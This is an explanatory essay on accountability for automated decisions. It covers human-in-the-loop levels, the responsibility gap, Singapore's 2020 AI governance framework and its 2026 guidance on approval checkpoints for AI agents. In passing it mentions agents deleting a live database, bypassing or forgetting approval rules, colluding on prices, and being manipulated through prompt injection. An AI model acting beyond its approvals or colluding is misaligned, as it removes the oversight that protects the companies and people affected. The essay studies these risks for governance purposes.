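# Accountability in automated decisions: when an AI system may act without a human in the loop

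## What it means for a machine to decide, and for someone to answer for it

Automated decision-making is the use of software to settle a question about a person or an organisation, such as whether to grant a loan or stop a welfare payment. Some of these systems apply rules that people wrote. Others use machine learning, in which software derives its own rules from past examples. Whoever uses such a system has to decide how harmful a possible mistake must be before a person has to take part in the decision, and who answers for a wrong decision that the system made without a person.

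Suppose a bank uses a model to score loan applications on income, debts and repayment history, and one applicant's score falls below the cut-off. With a *human in the loop*, a loan officer receives the score as a recommendation and must approve the refusal before it goes out. With a *human over the loop* (some writers say "on the loop"), the software sends refusals by itself while an officer watches and can step in. With a *human out of the loop*, the software sends the refusal seconds after the application arrives, and nobody has read the file or had a chance to stop the letter. This is full automation, even if the applicant complains the next day and a person then reviews the case, because the refusal has already taken effect.

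Singapore's data protection regulator, the PDPC, uses these three levels in its *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework* (2020) to match human involvement to possible harm. Under the framework, the system must give a human in the loop enough information to make an informed decision, such as the factors behind a recommendation and their weights.

A recommendation can turn into a decision without anyone planning it. If a loan officer has forty seconds for each file and sees only the score, the cut-off determines the outcome in practice, even though the officer formally makes the decision. Automation bias, the tendency to trust an automated system's output too much, can also lead reviewers to approve wrong recommendations that they would have rejected if they had worked through the file unaided.

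In *Killer Robots*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow (2007) describes research on military cockpit software that turns raw radar data into icons marked friend or foe. The pilot fires based on the software's classification.

Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, would drop the loop metaphor for decision systems. They point out that early robotics had a real loop, in which readings came in from sensors and instructions went back to motors, and an engineer could draw the human on the diagram. A loan decision has no such return path. They think the phrase now serves mostly to reassure, and they would rather ask whether the machine acts unless someone stops it or waits for an instruction to proceed, what the person can see, and whether intervening has any effect. That seems right as a warning, but the loop labels still have one use, which is to identify who has to act before a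 decision takes effect. They don't show how well that person acts.

### What answering involves

Bovens defines accountability in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has a duty to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. In the loan case, the bank is the actor. The forum might be an ombudsman who asks whether this refusal was a mistake, or a court that asks whether it broke discrimination law. The consequence might be a fine, a reversed decision or bad publicity. For Bovens, the possibility of consequences is enough, even if none follow. Without that possibility, the bank is only supplying information. Publishing a full technical description of its scoring model, for example, makes a bank transparent but does not by itself make it accountable.

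Novelli, Taddeo and Floridi (2023), in *Accountability in artificial intelligence*, apply this scheme to AI and list further parts, including the standard by which the forum judges. This standard is easy to overlook, but if nobody has defined a wrongful refusal, an ombudsman can ask questions and still have no basis for judging the answers.

Moral responsibility, unlike accountability, concerns whether a person deserves praise or blame. Liability is the legal duty to compensate for harm or to bear a penalty. The three often coincide, but not always. A new chief executive may have to explain to a parliamentary committee a scoring error that predates the appointment, and yet be blameless. An engineer who knew that the training data were bad and kept quiet deserves blame even if no forum ever finds out. Under strict liability, which requires no proof of carelessness, a company can owe money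 although nobody in it did anything wrong.

Several parties might answer for the refused loan. The developer built the model, and the bank, as the deployer, put it to use. Inside the bank, an operator runs the system day to day, a reviewer may approve or override its output, and a director (in a government agency, a senior official) authorised the arrangement. Political scientists call the difficulty of deciding which of them is responsible the problem of many hands. An organisation's conduct is often, as Bovens puts it, "the interplay between fatherless traditions and orphaned decisions", because committees shape a policy and their members leave before it does any damage.

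A forum can hold the organisation itself to account, which spares it the work of sorting out who did what. It can also call the person at the top, who then answers for everyone below, as ministers do. In theory it could hold any member to account, whatever their role, but Bovens thinks this is rarely fair. In the frauds at Eurostat, the European Union's statistics office, a director who ordered secret accounts was in a very different position from a statistician who only processed data. Judging individuals by their own contribution is the fairest method, but it is also the hardest for an outsider to apply. The operator nearest the machine is usually the easiest person to find, but that is not a good reason to blame them.

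### Harm, and when to check for it

How much human involvement a decision calls for depends on the probability, severity and reversibility of the harm it could do. Probability is how often a harmful error happens, and severity is how bad it is for the person affected. A shop can recommend the wrong biscuits half the time and do almost no harm. Reversibility is how fully and easily someone can undo the error. A bank can withdraw a mistaken loan refusal on Monday, but if the applicant needed the money the previous Friday to buy a house, another buyer may already have the house.

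Designers can sometimes reduce one kind of error by accepting more of another. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Matthias describes a program that looks for lung cancer cells in biopsy images. Its makers tuned it to miss cancers very rarely, and took less care to prevent false alarms. A false alarm can cost a patient money and cause great distress, but it is not immediately life-threatening.

An organisation can have a person check a decision beforehand, as when a loan officer approves a loan, or afterwards, through an appeal or an audit. An appeal reopens one case at the request of the person affected, while an audit examines many decisions for errors. Control includes anything that steers conduct, before or after the fact. Accountability in Bovens's sense comes afterwards, when an actor gives an account of their conduct, although an official who expects questions will often behave differently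 beforehand. So a human in the loop does not by itself make anyone accountable, and someone can still answer for a fully automated decision.

Prior checks add time to every case, including the many that the system got right. They can also defeat the purpose of using a machine. The cancer program was meant for places with no experienced pathologist, and Matthias remarks that if every machine could have a human expert to control it, nobody would need the machine. Later checks take less time, but they come too late to prevent irreversible harm, and an appeal helps only applicants who suspect a mistake and have the energy to fight it. However, an audit can reveal patterns that no single file shows, such as a model refusing good applicants from one district twice as often as those from another.

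### The responsibility gap

Many hands make the responsible person hard to find. Matthias argues that with learning machines there may be no such person.

He argues that people deserve blame only if they know the relevant facts and have control over what they do. The manufacturer of an ordinary machine passes control to the operator through a manual that specifies what the device will do in normal use. Someone who burns the house down with a candle is therefore at fault, unless the candle exploded, in which case the manufacturer is. He then considers a lift that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower and one day strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour. The executive misses a meeting and his firm loses money. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, since the lift had changed its own settings after installation. Nobody in the building told it to do so either.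 A system that learns by trial and error has to make some errors, so its designer must permit them. If the system is a neural network, which stores what it has learned as a large set of numerical weights, engineers can test its behaviour but cannot simply read what it has learned from those weights.

Sparrow reaches a similar conclusion by elimination. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender, perhaps because it has calculated that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden. Its programmers may have warned the buyers that it could choose wrong targets, and blaming them for its choices would be like blaming parents for what their grown children do. The commanding officer accepted a risk, as anyone who fires artillery does, but did not choose this target. Punishing the machine makes sense only if it can suffer in a way that people would recognise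 as suffering, and Sparrow doubts that any machine will. He compares such weapons to child soldiers, who act too independently for a commander to control but cannot bear full responsibility.

Put together, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People deserve blame for an outcome only if they could control and foresee it.
2. Learning systems produce some outcomes that the people who build and use them could neither control nor foresee.
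3. The system itself cannot deserve blame.
4. So for some outcomes nobody deserves blame.
5. It is unfair to make people answer for harm for which they deserve no blame.
6. So for some outcomes nobody can fairly answer.

Sparrow concludes that armies should not deploy autonomous weapons, because a just war requires that someone can be held responsible for each death. Matthias thinks that giving up learning machines is unrealistic, and calls for changes in moral practice and legislation instead.

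It is unclear how many real systems fit the second premise. Sparrow grants that the weapons of 2007 were still comparable to other long-range weapons that may go astray. A bank that freezes its model after training and tests it before release is not in the lift maker's position either, though it may be unable to explain why the model rejected a particular applicant. AI agents, which plan and take actions over several steps, such as changing records or making payments, fit the premise better. Medsker and Virmani (2026) observe in *The accountability vacuum* that an agent's actions result from a mixture of training data, objectives, design choices and live inputs that no single party fully controls, and that agents act faster than a person can intercept.

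### Replies to the argument

Medsker and Virmani reject "the system did it" as an explanation. When an agent deletes a company's live database, someone has defined its permissions, designed its training and authorised its use. They argue that the word "autonomous" obscures this because engineers use it for software that runs without step-by-step prompting, while philosophers after Kant use it for a being that can give itself moral law. Schieman, in a preprint on Sparrow's argument, likewise grants that people are, in an obvious sense, responsible for the lethal robots they release.

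This reply contradicts the first premise if "control" means control over the particular outcome. On this view, people can be responsible if they controlled the choice to deploy and foresaw the *kind* of error. Matthias anticipated this objection. He allows that a lift maker may be at fault for not advertising the risks, but treats that as a separate point, and he sets aside statistical knowledge of a machine's performance because it cannot rule out any given error. He seems to set it aside too quickly. A driver who speeds past a school cannot foresee which child will step into the road, but people still blame the driver. A bank that launches a model knowing that it will wrongly refuse one good applicant in fifty has also chosen to run a risk. Whether the bank deserves blame depends on whether the risk was reasonable, and human loan officers turn away good applicants too. The reply does not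 cover harm of a kind that nobody had reason to expect.

Liability without fault covers even that case because it doesn't depend on blame. It contradicts the fifth premise, since the law can make a company pay for harm that was nobody's fault. This need not be unfair, because the company chose the activity and profits from it. Matthias mostly treats moral and legal responsibility together, which makes this solution harder to see, although he does mention taxation and insurance as ways to spread the cost of blameless accidents. Lawmakers still have to write the rule, and the European Union has withdrawn its proposed AI Liability Directive. Money may well satisfy a refused borrower, but it would not satisfy the relatives in Sparrow's example, who in his view have a right to know who was responsible for the death and what that person's reasons were.

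The remaining reply comes from the debate on autonomous weapons, where campaigners and governments called for "meaningful human control" without agreeing on what it meant. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, propose two necessary conditions for it.

They call one of them *tracking*: the system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it and to the relevant facts. They borrow the test from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, and it concerns what the system would do if things were different. For the loan model it might read:

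- if the applicant could not repay, the system would refuse;
- if the applicant could repay, the system would not refuse.

Good results on test data do not prove that a system is responding to the relevant facts. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite an image classifier that told wolves from huskies very successfully, but it turned out to be responding to the snow behind the wolves. A model that refuses people because of their postcode could have the same defect, and keep refusing them however much their income rose.

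The other condition is *tracing*. A drunk driver may be incapable of steering at the moment of the crash, but the blame traces back to the earlier decision to drink. Similarly, at least one person involved in designing or using the system must be in a position to understand both what it can do and that others may justly hold them responsible for its effects. Suppose the vendor's engineers know that the model is unreliable for the self-employed but consider lending to be the bank's business, while the bank's lending director accepts responsibility but believes that the model works for everyone. Neither the engineers nor the director meets both requirements, so there is a gap in responsibility.

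According to this reply, the second premise is false because loss of control is a fault of design and organisation that people can prevent. On this account, a fully automated system can be under meaningful human control, while the officer with forty seconds per file may not be exercising any. The standard is demanding, and its proponents doubt that military commanders currently satisfy the tracing condition. The account also leaves open whose reasons a system should track and how reliably. Control does not guarantee good conduct either, since a commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack is both in control of the weapon and guilty.

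*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and argues that losing control at a lower level need not mean losing it at a higher one. A bank might not control any individual loan refusal and still keep the rate of wrongful refusals below a limit. To do so, it needs a working cycle of sensing, deciding and intervening. Sensing is difficult in lending because the bank finds out when a borrower defaults, but ordinarily never learns that it refused someone who would have repaid, unless it lends to some low scorers as an experiment or the applicant appeals.

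## Singapore's 2020 framework: matching human involvement to probability and severity of harm

Singapore's PDPC published its *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework* in January 2019 and revised it a year later. It is voluntary guidance for companies that use AI on a large scale, and following it does not excuse them from any law. In the launch statement, IMDA's *Singapore releases Asia's first Model AI Governance Framework* (2019), the government called it a living document and invited companies to try it out and send comments. (IMDA is the media and telecommunications regulator, and the PDPC is part of it.)

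Allen, Loo and Luna Campoverde (2025), in *Governing intelligence*, call this approach "quasi-regulation", meaning that the government influences what businesses do without binding them. When they wrote, Singapore had no general statute on AI. The framework also does not address legal liability, so anyone harmed by an automated decision would have to rely on ordinary law, such as contract, negligence or data protection.

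The method has spread beyond Singapore. The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN, 2024) uses the same three levels of human involvement in its guide, and The ASEAN Magazine's *A Business-friendly ASEAN Guide for AI Ethics and Governance* describes the same two measures of risk, probability and severity.

### The procedure

Paragraphs 3.8 to 3.18 of the second edition cover the choice between keeping a human in, over or out of the loop. A company starts with its commercial objective, such as more consistent decisions, lower costs or a new feature for customers. It weighs this against the risks, guided by its corporate values, which may reflect the norms of the places where it operates. Risks vary by country and by use. The PDPC suggests that automatic approval of travel insurance may be less risky than algorithmic trading for sophisticated investors. Some risks appear only in aggregate.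 For example, if many people follow the same stock-picking algorithm, they may all buy and sell together and make the market more volatile. A company that departs from its own values should do so deliberately and write down why.

Next, the company places the decision in a two-by-two matrix according to the probability and severity of harm to the person or organisation that the decision is about. What counts as harm depends on the sector, and could be a wrong diagnosis at a hospital or a poor product recommendation at a shop. The company then chooses a level of human involvement. Afterwards it keeps that choice under review, with a documented risk assessment and a plan for what to do if its precautions fail.

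For safety-critical systems, the PDPC also recommends that a person be able to take control, with enough information from the system to make a meaningful decision, and that the system shut down safely where human control is impossible. The PDPC wrote in 2019 that organisations "should ensure" this, but changed the wording in 2020 to say that doing so "would be prudent".

The second edition also changed the meaning of "over the loop". In 2019 the term meant only that a person could adjust the system's parameters while it ran, as a driver can change a satnav's route during a trip. The 2020 definition adds a supervisor who can take over when something unexpected happens.

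The four boxes of the matrix contain no levels of human involvement. A reader has to get those from the examples and from a one-page summary, PDPC's *Responsible AI Made Easy for Organisations*, which merges the two axes into a single scale. Full automation is at the low end of that scale, a human over the loop in the middle and a human in the loop at the high end. Together they give this much:

| | Low probability of harm | High probability of harm |
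|---|---|---|
| High severity | No answer | In the loop |
| Low severity | Out of the loop | Out of the loop, in the food example |

### Food, regulations and taxis

In the food example, an online shop wants to recommend products automatically, based on what customers have browsed and bought. The harm is a recommendation that does not meet the customer's perceived needs. Its severity is low because the customer still decides whether to buy. Its probability depends on how good the system is, but low severity is enough to take the human out of the loop whether the probability is high or low.

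Suade sells software that helps financial institutions produce reports for regulators and analyse the impact of existing regulations. Suade keeps a human in the loop because interpreting the results takes legal or policy knowledge, and a client that follows bad advice could break the rules at considerable cost. For tuning the model, however, it puts the human over the loop. By default, the model favours false alarms over missed problems, but people can adjust it for clients who prefer the opposite.

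Grab, a ride-hailing company, uses AI to match drivers with passengers, taking into account which trips drivers prefer and where they like to start and end the day. It makes over 5,000 allocations a minute. If a person spent ten seconds reviewing each one, Grab would need about 833 people working at once without a pause, or about 2,500 in eight-hour shifts to cover a whole day at that rate. Grab concluded that human allocation was not technically feasible and that a poor match often does little or no harm to life. It took the human out of the loop and continues to review how well the model performs.

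Grab's two reasons happen to support the same choice here, but only the harmlessness of a poor match is a reason to accept automation. The size of the workload just shows that one safeguard is unavailable.

They can also conflict, and the framework deals with this only in a footnote. It lists further factors that companies may consider:

- whether the harm is physical or intangible;
- whether it is reversible, and whether the person affected can obtain recourse;
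- whether it is feasible or meaningful for a human to take part.

On the last of these, the PDPC notes that a human in the loop would be unfeasible in high-speed trading and impractical in driverless vehicles. Nobody could approve each turn of a car's wheel in time. But a crash can kill, which is a reason to involve a human even where doing so is impractical, and the footnote does not explain how to settle this conflict. The advice on safety-critical systems helps a little, because a car that can stop safely needs less supervision. Elsewhere the framework recommends considering alternatives to AI when the burden of using it ethically would outweigh the benefit. A company could combine these recommendations into a sensible answer, but it could also read the footnote as permission to leave humans out of the loop whenever involving them is impractical.

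### Where the matrix runs out

The framework sets no numerical thresholds for high probability or high severity, whereas Canada's government scores its systems with points. A bank could therefore call a loan refusal low in severity, automate it entirely and still say that it had followed the framework. In 2019 the PDPC used processing a bank loan as its example of a decision with less impact than a medical diagnosis, but in 2020 it replaced the loan with a product recommendation. HSBC treats loans more cautiously than full automation would. According to the PDPC's *Compendium of Use Cases*, its model scores each application, and staff weigh the score alongside the applicant's debts and credit history before they decide.

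The empty box in the table is a bigger problem, because many of the hardest cases belong there. Examples include a good diagnostic model that occasionally misses a cancer and a fraud filter that sometimes freezes the account of someone about to pay for an operation. The single scale in the one-page summary doesn't help, since a rare disaster belongs at the top for severity and at the bottom for probability.

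The company also decides what counts as harm, and that choice can determine the result of the assessment. The first edition's version of the food example included a warning, dropped from the second, that the system might keep promoting sugary drinks to certain people and that the shop should consider adjusting it because of concerns about diabetes. These customers may want the drinks, so if harm means failing to meet perceived needs, promoting them counts as harmless even when the customers are diabetic. Grab's assessment has a similar gap, at least as the framework reports it. It covers harm to life, which is a natural concern for passengers, but not drivers' earnings, which also depend on the allocations. A small, constant bias against one driver could cost that driver a good deal over a year.

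The Non-Profit Working Group on AI, a group of AI researchers, data scientists and members of non-profit organisations, noted in its *Response to the PDPC's "A Proposed Model AI Governance Framework"* (2019) that the first edition acknowledged help only from corporations and trade organisations. The group wanted the regulator to seek out academics and civil society too, perhaps through citizens' juries. It also suggested choosing the level of oversight by comparing the system's false positives and false negatives with those of people deciding the same cases. The second edition's procedure for choosing a level does not include this comparison.

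There is a good case for keeping the framework loose. It is meant for hospitals and clothes shops alike, and a threshold that suited a hospital would be absurd for a shop. Finance and healthcare are still subject to their own rules. The regulator could also learn from companies before fixing anything in law, and it revised the text within a year, adding reversibility and feasibility. Allen and colleagues point out that Singapore is small and imports most of its technology, so a soft approach lets it avoid clashing with the different rules of the United States, the European Union and China. They add that its government can legislate quickly if it has to.

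They also doubt whether voluntary compliance will provide enough accountability as AI spreads, and this seems the weaker side of the arrangement. In Bovens's terms, a company that follows the framework prepares an account of its conduct, but no forum has to examine that account, and the company faces no consequences if it is bad. The Non-Profit Working Group on AI also argued that safeguards take time and money, so a company is less likely to adopt them if it thinks its rivals are ignoring them and rushing to market.

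### When review is worth its cost

A framework can leave its thresholds flexible and still be specific about the reasons for involving a human. The official guidance contains most of what a more exact rule needs, but in different places. The matrix covers probability and severity of harm. The World Economic Forum's *Companion to the Model AI Governance Framework* (2020), a self-assessment guide written with the Singapore regulators, adds two considerations. It recommends a human in the loop where human judgement can significantly improve the decision, as in pricing bids for commodities worth millions of dollars. It also lists the cost of reviewing every transaction as a factor, and suggests full automation where a model makes thousands or millions of tiny decisions, such as forecasting spare parts for an airline.

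Suppose a system makes a harmful error with probability *p*, and each error causes a loss *L*. Without review, the expected loss per decision is *p* × *L*. If a reviewer corrects a share *d* of the errors, review saves *p* × *L* × *d*. Against this stands *c*, the cost of the reviewer's time and of the delay. Reviewers also sometimes reverse decisions that were right, and *w* is the expected loss per decision from doing so. Review therefore pays when

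*p* × *L* × *d* > *c* + *w*

Suppose, using invented figures, that one taxi allocation in twenty is poor, that each poor one wastes $1 worth of people's time, and that a reviewer would fix half of them. Review would then save an average of 2.5 cents per allocation (0.05 × $1 × 0.5). Ten seconds of work by someone paid $18 an hour costs 5 cents, so review costs more than it saves, even before counting the passenger's extra wait and the good matches that the reviewer spoils. Review might be worthwhile if the model were much worse, since the saving would exceed 5 cents if more than one allocation in ten were poor.

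Neither *p* nor *d* can be greater than one, so the saving can never exceed *L*. If a bad biscuit recommendation causes the customer 4 cents' worth of annoyance and a check costs 5 cents, the check is not worthwhile at any error rate. The reasoning in the food example therefore holds when the loss is smaller than the cost of the check, because only then is low severity enough by itself to justify skipping it. Above that level, probability matters too.

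Now suppose a bank refuses mortgages automatically, 2% of its refusals are mistaken, and each mistake costs $20,000, mostly to an applicant who loses a house. An officer who reviews refusals would catch half of the mistakes, saving 0.02 × $20,000 × 0.5, or $200 per refusal. Each review takes half an hour of the officer's time, which costs $30. The officer also wrongly approves 1% of the applicants whom the model was right to refuse, at $5,000 each in bad debts, which adds about $49 per refusal. Review saves $200 and costs $79, so the bank should have an officer review its refusals.

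The result depends heavily on *d*. If the officer is rushed and catches only a tenth of the mistakes, review saves $40 but still costs $79, and the break-even point is about 20%. *d* should be measured, as experiments on human reviewers have tried to do. A company that adds a reviewer without knowing *d* may be paying for approvals that catch few mistakes.

The rule also explains why the matrix gives no useful guidance for severe but improbable harm. Suppose an error costs $1 million, a reviewer would catch half of all errors, and review costs $80 per decision in all. If one decision in a thousand goes wrong, review saves an average of $500 per decision and is worth having. If one in a hundred thousand does, review saves only $5 and isn't worth having, yet the matrix puts both cases in the same box.

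For the driverless car, *d* is close to zero, because nobody can react in time to correct an individual steering decision. Requiring a person to approve each decision therefore fails the test, however severe a crash would be. Whether the car is safe enough to put on the road is a separate question, which depends on how its remaining risk compares with a human driver's and on its other safeguards.

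### Reviewing only some of the cases

The probability of error usually varies between cases, so a company can review those where the model is most likely to be wrong. DBS, a Singapore bank, does this with alerts about possible money laundering. It trained a model to sort the alerts from an older system, which produced many false alarms. Staff review alerts when the model's confidence is low, and examine those with a high risk rating in detail, but nobody reviews an alert that the model is highly confident is false. DBS tested the model on about 4,500 alerts kept out of the training data, then ran it alongside the existing system for four months on about 4,600 more.

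The PDPC describes this as a human over the loop. A team monitors the model's overall performance every month, but no human is involved when the model clears an individual alert. The arrangement also depends on the model being unsure when it is wrong. If it confidently clears a real money launderer, nobody sees the file. Reviewing a random sample of the cleared alerts would take little effort and show how often that happens.

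IBM reached a similar arrangement in stages, according to the PDPC's *Volume 2* of use cases. Its quality engineers in Singapore first reviewed all of a model's predictions about which hardware batches were likely to be defective. Later they reviewed only the batches that the model flagged as high-risk, and the average time an engineer spent fell from 30 minutes to a few. Starting with full review also produces the figures for *p* and *d* that a company needs before it can sensibly stop reviewing every prediction, though the case study does not mention this advantage.

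RenalTeam, which runs dialysis centres, compared a model with its staff much as the working group had recommended. For a month, nurses recorded which patients they expected to end up in hospital, and engineers then ran the model on the same patients' data. The model's precision was 36% better than the nurses', meaning it raised fewer false alarms. RenalTeam still left the final decision to the nurses, because an error in either direction can affect a patient's life.

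Under the rule, the severity of the harm alone does not justify that choice. A nurse who overrules a better model may do more harm than good, which *w* is meant to account for. But precision doesn't show how many real emergencies the model missed, and a nurse can notice things about a patient that are not in the data. RenalTeam would need to know whether nurses who have seen the model's prediction do better than the model alone, which its test did not measure.

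### Whose loss, and whose right

The rule adds everyone's losses together, but a company deciding for itself may count only its own. In the mortgage example, suppose the bank's share of the $20,000 is $1,000 in lost profit. Review then saves the bank 0.02 × $1,000 × 0.5, or $10, and costs it $79. A bank that counts only its own losses will dismiss the officer, even though review is worth $200 per refusal when the applicants' losses are included.

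The published cases suggest this worry is realistic. The PDPC reports that a bank using identity checks from the company Callsign may reduce human involvement because of poor customer satisfaction scores, or because handling customer feedback costs too much. Both considerations belong in *c*, but nothing in the framework requires the bank to weigh them against the loss to a customer whose account a fraudster empties.

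The insurer Sompo has a better arrangement for personal accident claims. A model sorts them, and the company pays the low-risk ones immediately while investigators decide the suspicious ones. If the model wrongly clears a claim, Sompo, which chose to automate, loses the money. If it wrongly flags one, the claimant has to wait, but a person makes the decision.

Even a count of every loss would leave out people's rights. An applicant may be entitled to reasons or a hearing, whether or not the benefits justify the expense. The rule also permits a system to treat a small group badly if the total harm is low enough, as when a model works for nearly everyone but regularly fails people with an unusual employment history. The PDPC comes closest to recognising such rights in its advice on dealing with customers, where it considers it "reasonable" to offer human review of a fully automated decision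 that may materially affect a consumer. Because the framework is voluntary, a customer cannot insist on that review.

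## Singapore's 2026 guidance: approval points for AI agents and duties for banks

A company using the 2020 matrix rates one kind of decision at a time, such as a taxi allocation or a product recommendation. This is harder with an AI agent, because the company may not know beforehand which steps the agent will take. An agent told to keep a warehouse stocked might look up inventory, forecast demand, compare suppliers, place an order and pay for it. Most of these steps are harmless, but one or two could cost a lot of money.

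IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) adapts the earlier approach to AI agents. Like the earlier framework, it is voluntary. It focuses on agents that run on generative AI models, usually large language models. More than 60 companies commented on the first version before version 1.5 came out on 20 May 2026, and a small update followed on 5 June.

Errors in one step can spread to later ones. In IMDA's example, an agent managing a supply chain hallucinates an inventory figure (a plausible number with no basis) and then orders far too much or too little stock. The agent may carry out every later step correctly, so a manager who sees only the purchase order could find a real supplier, a fair price and a sensible delivery date.

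Long tasks also give an agent more chances to go wrong. If it makes a mistake in 1% of its actions, and the mistakes are independent, a task of 50 actions has about a 40% chance (1 − 0.99⁵⁰) of containing at least one. Real agents sometimes correct their own mistakes, which lowers the figure, but an early mistake can also make later ones more likely.

Having a person approve every action would catch some of these mistakes. But 50 approvals at 30 seconds each take 25 minutes, and a person might have done the whole task in that time. IMDA accepts that continuous human oversight of every agent becomes impractical at scale. It also warns that constant approval requests tire people out and encourage automation bias, which researchers have studied experimentally in other automated systems.

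Agents that interact can cause problems that testing each one separately may not reveal. A customer service agent might offer refunds to close complaints quickly while another agent, set up to protect revenue, blocks them. Pricing agents at rival companies might observe each other and settle on higher prices without being told to collude.

### What an agent can do and how freely it decides

IMDA distinguishes an agent's *action-space*, the actions its tools and permissions allow, from its *autonomy*, the degree to which it can decide for itself how to reach a goal. A software agent that can search and read any file to diagnose a fault, but cannot change anything, has a lot of autonomy and a small action-space. One that can browse the web and modify files, but needs approval at each step, has a large action-space and little autonomy. An agent that independently writes code, tests it and releases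 it to customers has a large action-space and a lot of autonomy.

The distinction is useful because a limit on tools still works when the agent reasons badly. An agent without write access to a database cannot delete it, whatever it concludes. In terms of the cost rule for the 2020 framework, shrinking the action-space mostly reduces *L*, the loss from an error, while reducing autonomy mostly reduces *p*, the probability of one. IMDA's risk factors follow roughly the same division:

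| Factors affecting impact | Factors affecting likelihood |
|---|---|
| How much error the field tolerates, and how many important processes depend on the agent | How freely the agent plans its own work |
| Access to sensitive data | Complexity of the task |
| Access to external systems | Exposure to external systems |
| Whether the agent can change data or only read it, and how many kinds of action it can take | Whether an outside company supplies or operates the agent |
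| Reversibility of its actions | Complexity of the whole system, such as several agents that interact |

External systems are in both columns. They can make an error worse, because an agent can leak data to them or overload them with requests, and more likely, because they can contain text written to manipulate the agent (a "prompt injection").

Reversibility, which was in a footnote in the 2020 guidance, is now a main factor. An agent can move a meeting it booked for the wrong day, but it cannot unsend an email to a client. Some database changes look easy to undo but are not, because they have created obligations elsewhere, such as under a contract or sale. Like the 2020 guidance, the 2026 guidance sets no weights or numerical thresholds, so two companies could rate the same agent quite differently.

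A person can be involved at four levels:

1. *Agent proposes, human operates.* A person reviews and approves every action.
2. *Agent and human collaborate.* The agent needs approval at significant steps, such as writing to a database or making a payment, and the person can pause it or take over at any time.
3. *Agent operates, human approves.* The agent needs approval only at critical steps or after failures, for example before deleting a database or paying more than a set amount.
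4. *Agent operates, human observes.* The agent needs no approval, though someone may audit its actions afterwards.

Only the first level keeps a human in the loop throughout. At the second and third levels, a person is in the loop for some actions and over or out of the loop for the rest. The fourth level, where the human "observes", is full automation if nobody looks until the audit. So a single label no longer describes the whole system well, and a company has to decide which actions need approval.

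### Where the agent must stop

IMDA recommends checkpoints for four kinds of action:

- **High-stakes actions**, such as editing sensitive data, making a final decision in healthcare or law, or doing anything that may create liability.
- **Irreversible actions**, such as permanently deleting data, sending messages or making payments.
- **Atypical actions**, as when an agent opens a database outside its normal work or picks a delivery route twice as long as the median.
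- **User-defined actions**, such as purchases above a limit that the user has chosen.

These overlap but catch different errors. A checkpoint for atypical actions needs a record of what is normal, and it won't stop a fraudulent payment of an ordinary amount. A checkpoint for all payments will stop it if the approver examines the payment. But a company that applied the second item literally would need a person to approve every email, including every reply from a customer service agent. The guidance leaves the company to decide which emails matter.

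Approvers also need requests that they can judge. IMDA recommends keeping these short and clear about the risk, with extra information such as a confidence score, instead of sending pages of logs. If the agent has drawn up a plan, letting the person edit it may be more productive than asking only for a yes or no. For high-risk actions, the company can require the person to write down their reasons before approving or rejecting.

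Tencent, the Chinese technology company, has different permission rules for different actions by its coding agent, CodeBuddy. CodeBuddy can read files without asking. It needs permission to edit them, and that permission lapses at the end of the session. Permission to run a system command can be permanent for a project, though CodeBuddy can ask again if a later command resembles an approved one but looks suspicious. It also explains complicated commands in plain language. To reduce the number of requests, users and organisations can relax the settings for projects such as prototypes that have no access to live systems. This makes sense as long as somebody tightens the settings again when the prototype goes live.

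A person can also approve a batch of work in advance. Terminal 3, a Hong Kong data privacy company, uses an agent to run its monthly payroll. Before each run, the human resources director issues a digital credential that specifies which employee records the agent may use, the contribution rates, the limits on expense claims and the maximum total bank transfer. Special hardware checks every action against the credential and blocks anything outside it. One approval covers hundreds of calculations, but these checks would not catch every mistake. For example, the agent could overpay one employee and underpay another without exceeding the maximum transfer.

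IMDA lists acting without required approval among the main risks of agents. It advises companies to build approval into the system where they can, because an agent may bypass or "forget" a rule that exists only in its prompt. This advice appears in a case study on OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that its developers launched with limited security controls.

IMDA recommends denying an action by default if human supervisors are unreachable, or if the agent attempts a new kind of action for which the company has no approval policy. For example, if an agent tries to make a large payment at 3 a.m. while the finance manager is asleep, the payment waits until morning. If the system instead treated silence as consent after a time limit, the payment would go through without anyone having reviewed it.

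Waiting is safe only if the delay does little harm. An agent defending a network against an intruder might need to disconnect a server, and an hour's wait could let the intruder copy everything on it. A company can prepare by naming a second approver or by authorising a reversible emergency measure beforehand, such as disconnecting the server but not wiping it. If it does neither, staff who find the agent waiting for approval every night will probably be tempted to give it broader permissions.

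### Sorting tickets at Dayos

Dayos, a Singapore company that sells automation software, replaced its own IT ticketing system with an agent. The change took 45 days and saves $121,000 a year in licence fees. The agent reads every internal request for IT help, rates how urgent and complex it is, and either resolves it or passes it to a person.

Before launch, Dayos scored each type of ticket on three questions: how bad a mistake would be, whether someone could undo the action, and whether a human could realistically review each step. The scores placed the ticket types in three tiers:

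| Tier | Share of tickets | Examples | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: low severity, fully reversible | 60% | Password resets, access requests, status inquiries | Resolve the ticket without an engineer |
| 2: moderate severity, partly reversible | 30% | Changes to accounting categories, corrections to links between systems, failed connections | Diagnose the fault and propose a fix, which an engineer must approve |
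| 3: high severity, limited reversibility | 10% | Releases of software to live systems, security changes, changes to permissions | Nothing |

In the first tier, the agent proposes a solution to the employee who sent the ticket and adjusts it until the employee is satisfied. Dayos calls this fully automated. The employee does confirm the result, but isn't checking it on the company's behalf. For each action, the agent records how it classified the ticket, its reasoning and its confidence. A designated reviewer audits a cross-section of these records biweekly.

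For a second-tier ticket, the agent checks logs, queries the connected systems, identifies the probable cause and writes a summary with a proposed fix. A qualified engineer must approve the fix before it is applied. The agent may not work on third-tier tickets for now. Dayos says it will reconsider this restriction for particular actions once safeguards such as real-time anomaly detection have worked in practice.

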